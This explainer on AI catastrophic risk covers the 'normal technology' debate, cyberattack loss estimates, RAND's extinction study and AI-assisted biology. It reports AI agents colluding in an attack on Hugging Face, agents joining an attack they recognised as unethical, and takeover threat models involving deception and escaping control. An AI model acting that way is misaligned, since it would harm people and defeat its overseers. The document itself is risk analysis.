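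But they also predicted that companies would use them mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They can point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which is known for caution, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise's and Uber's failures happened on public streets and were fairly easy to trace to them. A company testing an unreleased model in private has less to fear from its customers, and the harm may fall on someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that regulation should fill such gaps.

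### Defence, and why they oppose non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build a capable model that is impossible to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for dangerous materials, and they would give defenders the best AI available. Fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, are a precedent. They have been better at finding flaws than unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool of defence.

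The intrusion at Hugging Face supports them here. The company's AI-based monitoring detected it, and commercial models with strict safeguards then refused to help analyse it. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, similarly concludes that defenders need the best AI, because regulation would have to be global and he thinks that is close to impossible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), calls defence the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

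The AI Futures Project points out that defending with AI only works if that AI is on the defenders' side. If both sides' systems are misaligned, they might make a deal. This was purely a thought experiment until July, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart joined an attack because it would help the other agents. Those agents were not guarding anything, so this is only weak evidence about defensive AI, but it is a reason not to assume that one AI system will report another.

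Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose *non-proliferation*, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. They add that if thousands of products depend on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all. In their May 2026 essay, they estimate that downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain only that much time. They would rather spend the money on resilience.

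In reply, the AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI more widely would make a crisis easier to manage. After a terrorist attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily through a few large banks than across thousands of cryptocurrencies. The project also favours treaties between states and limits on large companies over a ban on downloadable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But if their worldview turns out to be wrong, this policy would be very hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A government could more easily lift a restriction that proved unnecessary.

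Resilience also depends on governments acting to build it. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Kapoor, said of the world's preparation for catastrophic risk, "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026, the two were less confident. They wrote that the AI transition would not be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that the US government's record on resilience was underwhelming. They have always described their view as partly a recommendation. As a forecast, it now amounts to saying that society could absorb the damage if governments did several things they have mostly not done.

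### Risks outside the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious omission, since armed forces are central to any arms race and now buy AI from civilian companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a single company could become so large that its failure might "take down civilization with it". Their example is an agent that controls almost all consumer devices and destroys the data on them. They propose preventing such concentration.

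They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where nobody doubts that some risk exists. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early March 2020 some careful people were still treating a global Covid pandemic as speculative. A speculative risk can still be large. METR found that agents recognised an attack as unethical and joined in anyway, which makes a true risk of zero harder to believe, though it does not show that AI will try to take over.

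Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that AI is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, which means that *p* is low in the formula for existential risk introduced earlier. They say much less about *Q*, the chance that humanity would avoid an existential outcome after such a catastrophe. Even if most of their claims are right, they have not shown that humanity could recover from a very large AI disaster.

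### Do small failures prevent large ones?

Optimists often add that people learn from accidents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading is thought to have helped cause, regulators introduced rules that halt trading automatically. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) makes this case for the Hugging Face attack and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released the worm to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug caused it to disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another stopped it, and five weeks later the first Computer Emergency Response Team was announced.

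The comparison shows that an institution can start quickly but take many years to work. The first team had four part-time staff. Much of the world still had no equivalent when the Melissa virus struck in 1999, and the international network did not come together until about 2005. Most of the delay came from a lack of trust, because strangers in different countries had to be willing to share embarrassing information. The Foundation for American Innovation itself doubts that there will be nearly two decades this time.

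Learning also requires people to notice an incident and agree about what went wrong. Anthropic took months to discover its own. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some people decided the Hugging Face attack was a marketing stunt. In August, an opinion piece in The National Interest, *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal." Those who took it seriously drew different lessons. Someone who agrees with Khlaaf will want better engineering, and someone who fears that the agents were misaligned will want companies to stop training such models until they understand why. Better engineering is cheaper, so companies may prefer the first lesson whether or not it is correct.

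### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take the problem from the other end and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They find four main possibilities:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
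- *Alignment*: very powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals.

The four are layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and only one has to hold. If each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6% of the time. If they all tended to fail for the same reason, such as a race between developers, that could rise to as much as 50%.

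Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI's abilities to level off, oppose a ban, and put little weight on alignment. They therefore rely mostly on oversight and on a possibility that fits awkwardly into the scheme, in which AI becomes very capable but people never let it become powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues object to relying on oversight because more powerful AI requires more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable people can make anything. They are considering thousands of years. With a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to keep the annual risk to about one in 9,500. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but people could reduce it by learning from failures. It also counts only failures from which nobody recovers, and Narayanan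 and Kapoor would deny that ordinary failures of control are anywhere near that severe.

People who hope for a ban need accidents to frighten governments into agreeing to one. They lose their best argument if the people who rely on oversight manage to prevent accidents for a while.

Cappelen and Hawthorne have also argued, with Josh Dever in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), that safety measures may delay failure until it does more harm. The argument depends on three assumptions: that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures encourage people to build more powerful systems before that failure. Suppose an agent without safeguards would delete a company's files next year. With safeguards, it works well for ten years and is running a national power grid when it fails.

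All three assumptions are open to challenge. Failure may not be inevitable, and people could use the ten years to find better methods. The argument also treats all safety measures alike. A filter that blocks bad behaviour most of the time may only delay a failure, but backups and manual controls reduce the damage when one happens, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience. Anyone who let small accidents happen so that people could learn from them would be harming real people for a benefit that might never arrive.

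Still, OpenAI's experience in July was uncomfortably similar. Staff patched the first breach and resumed testing, and the next failure reached another company.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

Some responses to these incidents are easier to undo than others. Albergotti (2026) wrote in August, in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, that OpenAI was slowing its most advanced work because of safety concerns. A slowdown gives people time to fix things, but the company can end it at any time, and the risk returns when the work speeds up again unless something else has changed.

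According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI also says it has moved towards isolating its systems more strictly and tightening its control over internet access and model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It now requires monitoring of highly capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or tests, the company says. These measures deal fairly directly with what went wrong in July, and they are more likely to last than a pause because they become part of how engineers work. But OpenAI could also relax them if they slowed it down, and monitoring a model's reasoning helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. OpenAI failed to act on its alerts before the attack.

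The public knows this much because OpenAI chose to share it. As Platformer points out, the company did not have to publish so much detail or let outside researchers in. It deserves credit for doing so, but a company with a more embarrassing incident might decide differently. The lasting achievement after 1988 was the creation of organisations whose job was to collect and share such information even when nobody was paying attention.

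Political opinion has moved too. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The newsletter *AI #185* describes a cascade of people admitting fears they had kept to themselves, which is roughly how Cappelen and colleagues imagine a cultural plateau beginning. But the bill is still far from becoming law, and an American law would not bind developers in other countries. The unity that a common danger brings can also fade within months, as Ord noted of Covid, while the network that grew out of the Morris worm took about seventeen years to build.

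## How much damage could an AI-driven attack on computers and infrastructure do?

The most damaging cyberattack on record cost roughly $10 billion, or about 0.01% of what the world produced that year. Insurers have modelled attacks that would cost hundreds of times as much, but nobody has carried one out. To cause losses on that scale, AI would have to overcome whatever has kept attacks small until now, and those obstacles differ between office computers and power grids.

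### What the worst incidents have cost

In June 2017, the Russian military released NotPetya, a *worm*, or malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next. It wiped the disks of the machines it reached, mostly in Ukraine, and spread from there to companies around the world. The Cipher Brief quotes a 2018 White House statement that called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

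The usual $10 billion estimate of the worm's damage is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found only one study that explained its method. That study added the $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine to the $7.3 billion in sales lost by firms further down their supply chains. It left out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. It may also have counted sales as lost when they moved to a competitor or a later month. A cruder estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost his country 0.5% of its GDP, is only $2.6 billion worldwide.

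An earlier version of the main study, *Pirates without Borders* by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), traced how the harm spread between companies. Losses among customers multiplied the initial fall in profits by four, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

An accident in July 2024 did comparable damage. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, a firm that models such outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. That is about 0.02% of annual US output. Most of the machines were working again within about a week.

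Everyday attacks add up to much more. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity of all kinds cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or 0.3% to 0.6% of its output. So AI could do a lot of economic damage just by making ordinary attacks more common.

### How far a worm could spread

A month before NotPetya, another worm called WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. It then slowed sharply because a researcher registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. Until then, the number of infected machines had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. Another twelve hours at that rate would have brought the total to roughly 250 million, and at the same cost per machine the damage would have been $2.2 trillion.

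Halstead and Righetti do this calculation, then explain why they don't believe the result. Only about 400 million computers could have caught the worm. It would have slowed as it ran out of new machines to infect, probably substantially once it had reached a third to a half of them. Meanwhile, people would have been disconnecting and repairing their computers. The cost per machine would also have fallen, because a company with a tenth of its computers infected may already have to stop work, so infecting the rest adds less.

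They estimate that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms would have caused on the order of $100 billion in damage, about 0.1% of world output at the time. They add that the same worms might do less harm today because security has improved. This gives a bound on the damage and a reason for it, but it applies to worms that damage data on ordinary computers. It doesn't cover an attack that destroys machinery, or a loss of data that nobody can recreate.

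### What insurers have modelled

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published much larger figures for a 2015 scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, D.C. According to Insurance Journal, this would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. According to Fortune (2015), the blackout would last about four days, and the extreme loss would be about 6% of US GDP. Lloyd's used a once-in-200-years benchmark for the scenario, but nobody has measured how often such an attack would happen.

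A more recent scenario involves an attack on a major payments system. Lloyd's estimates the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged over three levels of severity that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion and China $470 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023). Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion, so Lloyd's put the chance of any such attack within five years at about 4%. Lloyd's acknowledged that attacks like this "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

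| Event or scenario | What the figure counts | Period | Loss | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Losses of eight companies and of firms down their supply chains | Aftermath of the attack | $9 billion | 0.01% of a year's world output |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Direct losses of the largest US companies | Days | $5.4 billion | 0.02% of a year's US output |
| Worst-case worm of 2017 | Business losses and repairs worldwide | Aftermath of the attack | About $100 billion | 0.1% of a year's world output |
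| Blackout in the eastern US | Total effect on the US economy | A blackout of about four days and its after-effects | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 1.3% to 6% of a year's US output |
| Attack on a payments system | Lost GDP worldwide | Five years | $3.5 trillion | About 0.5% of five years' world output |

Much of the difference between the bottom row and the others comes from counting five years of knock-on effects across the whole world. *Lloyd’s human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024), from the same series, also covers five years, and its loss is nearly four times the bottom row's. A loss of half a percent of world output would mean a bad recession in some countries, but economies have recovered from worse.

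### What it would take to black out 100 million people

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates how large a blackout an attack would have to cause to do $100 billion of economic damage, which is about 0.3% of US output. The blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week. The paper is from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Halstead and Righetti also work.

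A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. The average American accounts for about $235 of output a day. A blackout doesn't stop all of that output, because some businesses have generators and others catch up later, but it also spoils food and damages equipment. If the net loss is around 60% of normal output, or $143 per person per day, 100 million people would lose $100 billion in seven days. At the same rate, 50 million people without power for a day and a half would lose about $11 billion. The August 2003 blackout was close to this second case. It hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for less than two days, and the official investigation reported estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the US share of the losses.

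Lloyd's estimates more than twice as much damage as GovAI does, even though the blackout it considers is slightly smaller and apparently shorter. Its total must therefore include a lot of harm that continues after power returns, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

GovAI's scenario, in which a hundred million people lose power for a week, is thousands of times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The best-known attack came in December 2015, when hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies. Allianz Commercial (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of homes lost power for six hours. The usual count is 225,000 customers, which comes to 1.35 million customer-hours without power. GovAI's scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, which is about 12,000 times as much if each customer is one person, or about 5,000 times as much if each is a household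 of two or three.

To keep the power off for a week, an attacker would have to physically damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or set off a cascading blackout and keep it going while operators try to restart the grid. GovAI examined both routes and found no single technical step that decides whether they succeed. The main constraint on attackers seems to be *operational capacity*, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

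That would be difficult because the targets have different owners, equipment and layouts. The attacker also needs engineers who understand each site as well as hackers who can get in, and has to stay hidden at every site until everything is ready, because discovery at one can alert all the others. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly judged in 2017 that a grid attack would take months of planning, large resources and a broad range of expertise.

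Halstead and Righetti think one difficult task holds back most people who want to build a destructive worm. They must find what the paper calls an *elite exploit*, a way into widely used software that gives the attacker high-level control and lets the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency, and both appeared within a few months of the leak. An AI system that became very good at finding such exploits could therefore make worms much more likely without giving much help to someone who wanted to black out half of the United States.

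### Who would want to

GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation largely deters them in peacetime. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Chinese intrusions into US energy systems that have not caused outages but could be used in a future conflict. It also mentions reports that US Cyber Command turned the power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 during the mission to capture Nicolás Maduro.

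*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes this restraint in one of its scenarios. A leading state-level hacking organisation cuts power to about a million US customers and causes billions of dollars in losses, but deliberately avoids damage that would make retaliation certain. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, says he expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up the best methods on everything.

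Mandia's argument depends on the best methods being scarce. Halstead and Righetti estimate that elite exploits plausibly cost between $100,000 and $10 million each to develop, so attackers save them for targets that matter. If AI made these exploits cheap, attackers would no longer have that reason to save them. Fear of retaliation would still restrain governments, but not an AI agent that nobody controls or a small group that wants as much destruction as possible.

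GovAI nevertheless advises against building expensive safeguards around the $100 billion scenario. An AI system that let unskilled people black out 100 million Americans would probably also let them do worse things in other fields, so other warning signs should appear first. A $10 billion grid attack looks considerably easier, and GovAI suggests it may be a more useful trigger for action.

### What keeps failures small

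Much of a power grid's protection is low-tech. After hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015, utility staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Software designed to attack one manufacturer's controls may also fail against another's. Operators can disconnect a compromised network, restore data from backups and send out repair crews. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, compared several blackouts and concluded that those caused by hackers had been milder and easier to fix than people feared. He considers a hacker-induced blackout affecting tens of millions of people highly improbable. But hackers have caused few blackouts so far, and they may not have been trying to do as much damage as they could.

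Backups and spare systems help only if they keep working when the original fails. Suppose four control centres can each replace the others, and each is out of action on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, all four are out together on one day in 100 million. But if they all run the same program, and it has a 0.1% chance each day of crashing at every centre at once, all four go down together about once every three years, even though the program fails only a tenth as often as each centre.

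According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, the shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled access to its network, and they constantly copied data to one another so that any of them could stand in for the rest. The NotPetya worm wiped nearly all of them at once. One copy of the data survived because a power cut had disconnected a server in Ghana before the attack. Without that power cut, Maersk would have lost the map of its own network.

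Large power transformers are often custom-built and can take more than a year to replace, so destroying many of them would cause a much longer blackout than switching them off. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* notes that Congress has told the US Department of Energy to assess options for stockpiling them. It adds that, according to some experts, the power industry still has no agreed way to measure its resilience.

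Repairs also depend on other services. Crews need fuel, fuel stations need electricity, and control rooms need working communications to tell crews where to go. Mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a limited time. Each service has a sensible emergency plan, but many of these plans rely on the other services working. People have to decide which service to restore first, and CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* criticizes the US government's coordination and central leadership even in smaller incidents.

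### Normal accidents

Such failures spread in the kind of system that the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are a natural result of how a system is built, however careful its operators are. They happen in systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that the parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding another safety device can make things worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest. In the CrowdStrike outage, for example, the software that crashed the computers was there to protect them.

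Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but less complex than nuclear plants. They have probably become more complex since then. Allianz Commercial points out that they used to operate in relative isolation and are now far more interconnected with each other and with other industries.

In the 2003 blackout, a software bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not notice that power lines were failing after touching overgrown trees. The failures spread across eight states and Ontario without anyone coordinating them. An attacker might therefore start a similar cascade by luck, which makes GovAI's constraint less reliable. But power came back fairly quickly, because automatic switches had disconnected lines and generators before they were damaged, leaving most of the equipment intact. GovAI's $100 billion scenario requires a blackout that is both widespread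 and long, and tight coupling can spread a blackout widely without prolonging it.

### What the AI models of 2026 can do

*Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that advanced AI is removing this limit. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Most of that increase came before AI was much use to hackers. If the paper is right, AI would weaken the kind of constraint that GovAI identified.

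The best evidence on this comes from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the *Critical* level of cyber capability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, that level covers a model that can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

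These results show great skill at breaking in, but the tests left out much of what makes a long blackout difficult to cause. AISI's range had no defenders to remove the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. To keep a grid down, an attacker would have to get into hundreds of different networks and stay in control while engineers cut the connections and switched to manual operation. A model that could break into any one of those networks might still be unable to keep control of them all.

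AI agents may be getting better at coordination, though. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face in July. They had only one target and did not have to keep anything broken for long, but a human organisation would need years to recruit that many hackers. GovAI's constraint probably still holds for a $100 billion blackout, but it would be unwise to assume that it will hold for many more years.

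Attacks on real infrastructure remain much smaller than these capabilities might suggest. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that in August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of hackers using AI-generated code against equipment common in water systems, energy plants and chemical plants. A few days later, news emerged that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Other power stations can usually make up for the loss of one plant.

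The change is more worrying for worms because the bottleneck is narrower. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked about twenty cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting events) what would happen if freely downloadable AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the typical respondent's estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

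The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They cannot rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach it. The figures are only a rough guide because there were so few respondents, but they suggest that AI could make losses on NotPetya's scale much more frequent without making the worst possible worm much more damaging.

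### Whether defenders keep up

The same models help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release, at five to ten times their previous rate. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once everybody has installed the fix, so these models could favour defenders in the long run.

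Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Somebody has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and a utility may have to take equipment out of service to do so. Surnow reports that the time between the public announcement of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. That is uncomfortably short even for a software company that updates its products automatically, and a small water company with decades-old controls and no security staff may be unable to fix its systems that quickly.

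Access to the best tools is also uneven. For the first two months, only about fifty organisations that run critical infrastructure could use Mythos, and the number later grew to about 200. Surnow expects the heaviest losses to fall on small and foreign firms, which are also least able to pay for the computing and staff needed for defence. But restricting the models keeps them away from some attackers. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a model became freely downloadable. The median respondent thought it would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was long enough.

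AI will probably make large technology companies safer fairly soon, but leave old or poorly funded infrastructure more exposed for some years. That infrastructure includes many of the services that keep people alive.

### When deaths and dollars diverge

All the estimates so far are in money, which is a poor guide to deaths. If card payments stopped for a week, businesses would lose billions, but almost nobody would die. Many people could die if a poor region lost electricity and water during a heatwave, yet the economic loss might be small because incomes there are low. Halstead and Righetti make a similar point about NotPetya, which may have hurt Ukrainians more than the dollar figures suggest, because a given sum matters more to people with low incomes.

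The harm from a blackout also depends on how long it lasts. On the first day, most of the harm is lost business, because hospitals have generators, water towers are full and people have food at home. After several days, generators run short of fuel and taps run dry because the pumps have no power. Patients who need dialysis, oxygen or refrigerated insulin are in danger. Daily economic losses may fall as businesses find ways to work, while daily deaths rise. An attacker can also choose targets where an outage is more likely to kill people. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that it was already theoretically possible to ask an AI model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline.

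Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, gives an idea of what months without power can do. Stix and colleagues use it as a benchmark for severe harm. The storm cost about $90 billion, or 87% of the island's annual GDP, and disrupted electricity and health care. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual died in the five months after the storm. The initial official count was 64, because most of the victims died later, often from illnesses that doctors could normally have treated.

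Those 3,000 deaths were about 0.09% of the population. To kill a tenth of humanity, an infrastructure collapse would have to be more than a hundred times as deadly and happen almost everywhere. No recorded cyberattack has come close to causing deaths on that scale. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from places that still had electricity, so we can infer little from its death rate about what would happen if most of the world lost power at once and nobody could send help.

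## Could AI cause deaths on a scale from which civilisation would not recover?

After a disaster that struck everywhere, survivors would have only one another and whatever supplies were left. Their chances of recovery would depend on how many there were and on whether the thing that killed everyone else was still active. Most research on recovery is about the number of survivors, but with AI, whether the threat is still active may matter more.

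### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out in detail how an AI system could kill everyone. They asked only whether it could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

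RAND's team considered three methods, starting with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the team thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

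The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which an AI system would have to find and destroy in some other way. In the report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team concluded that it could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule them out.

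The third method was to heat the planet deliberately. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. That tonnage is less than the world's annual plastic production, but making it would still take a huge industry, which would have to be concealed. RAND's team accepted this as a true extinction threat but could not see what AI would add to it.

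According to RAND, an AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

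The last requirement is probably the strongest limit today. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, so an AI system that killed most people would probably stop working long before it could kill the rest. This limit will weaken as robots take over more of the maintenance.

RAND's conclusion concerns only whether certain methods could kill every human being. The team did not estimate how likely anyone was to use them. The finding about nuclear weapons does not rule out billions of deaths and a civilisation that never recovers. The team assessed the methods mainly one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them, in which case no single method would have to be nearly perfect. They also acknowledged that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

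The first requirement is also open to question. RAND's team concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody was aiming at it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, describes how a very capable AI system might cause it without that aim, by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, regardless of whether people survived. Humans have wiped out many species in much this way. RAND argues against an unintended version of the heating scenario on the grounds that the work would have to be hidden from people, but this assumes that people who noticed it could still stop it.

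### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, rejects RAND's framing of the question. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The article says an AI system that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means, such as ordering some people to kill others or tricking a few into making weapons. In a comment below the article, the Observatory adds that such a system would not need to act quickly, since it might have billions of years.

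The Dutch example supports this argument more strongly than the Observatory says. After the surrender, the occupiers deported and murdered about 100,000 of the country's Jews, roughly three quarters of them. They could do this because they already controlled the police, the population registers and the railways. But the occupation ended after five years because the Allies still had armies outside the Netherlands. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether anyone would remain outside its control with the means to fight back.

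RAND's scepticism that AI could kill everyone depends partly on two obstacles that would disappear if nobody could stop an AI system. The system would not need to hide its actions, and it could send people to the isolated communities that a pathogen had missed. In RAND's defence, one reader said that it had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, and correctly noted that losing control does not make a nuclear warhead any more destructive. RAND has given good reasons to doubt that AI could kill everyone while people were still resisting, but it has not shown that humanity would be safe after losing the ability to resist.

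In the formula for existential risk introduced earlier, a nearly bloodless takeover falls under *s*, the chance of an existential catastrophe without a global catastrophe first. If people could never regain control, the takeover itself would be the existential catastrophe, even if any killing came centuries later or never. RAND has since begun to study more gradual losses of control. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a model, built with the mathematician Alvin Moon, of how AI could erode people's ability to set their own goals without any dramatic moment.

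The two organisations also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve disease monitoring. The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible. Vermeer's argument is strongest against a permanent halt. A temporary halt would delay the benefits, and judging whether the delay was worthwhile requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, which RAND did not provide.

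### What AI adds to biological weapons

People could also use AI to kill. Those who want to start a pandemic can do the laboratory work themselves, so they would not need robots, as the AI system imagined by RAND would. Very few people want to kill everyone, but such groups have existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to kill everyone except its own members. It tried to make a biological weapon and carried out lethal attacks with nerve agents.

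The best experimental evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main result was null, with 5.2% of the AI group completing the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

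Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial in which almost everybody fails cannot detect a moderate benefit. The participants with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The models tested are also now more than a year old.

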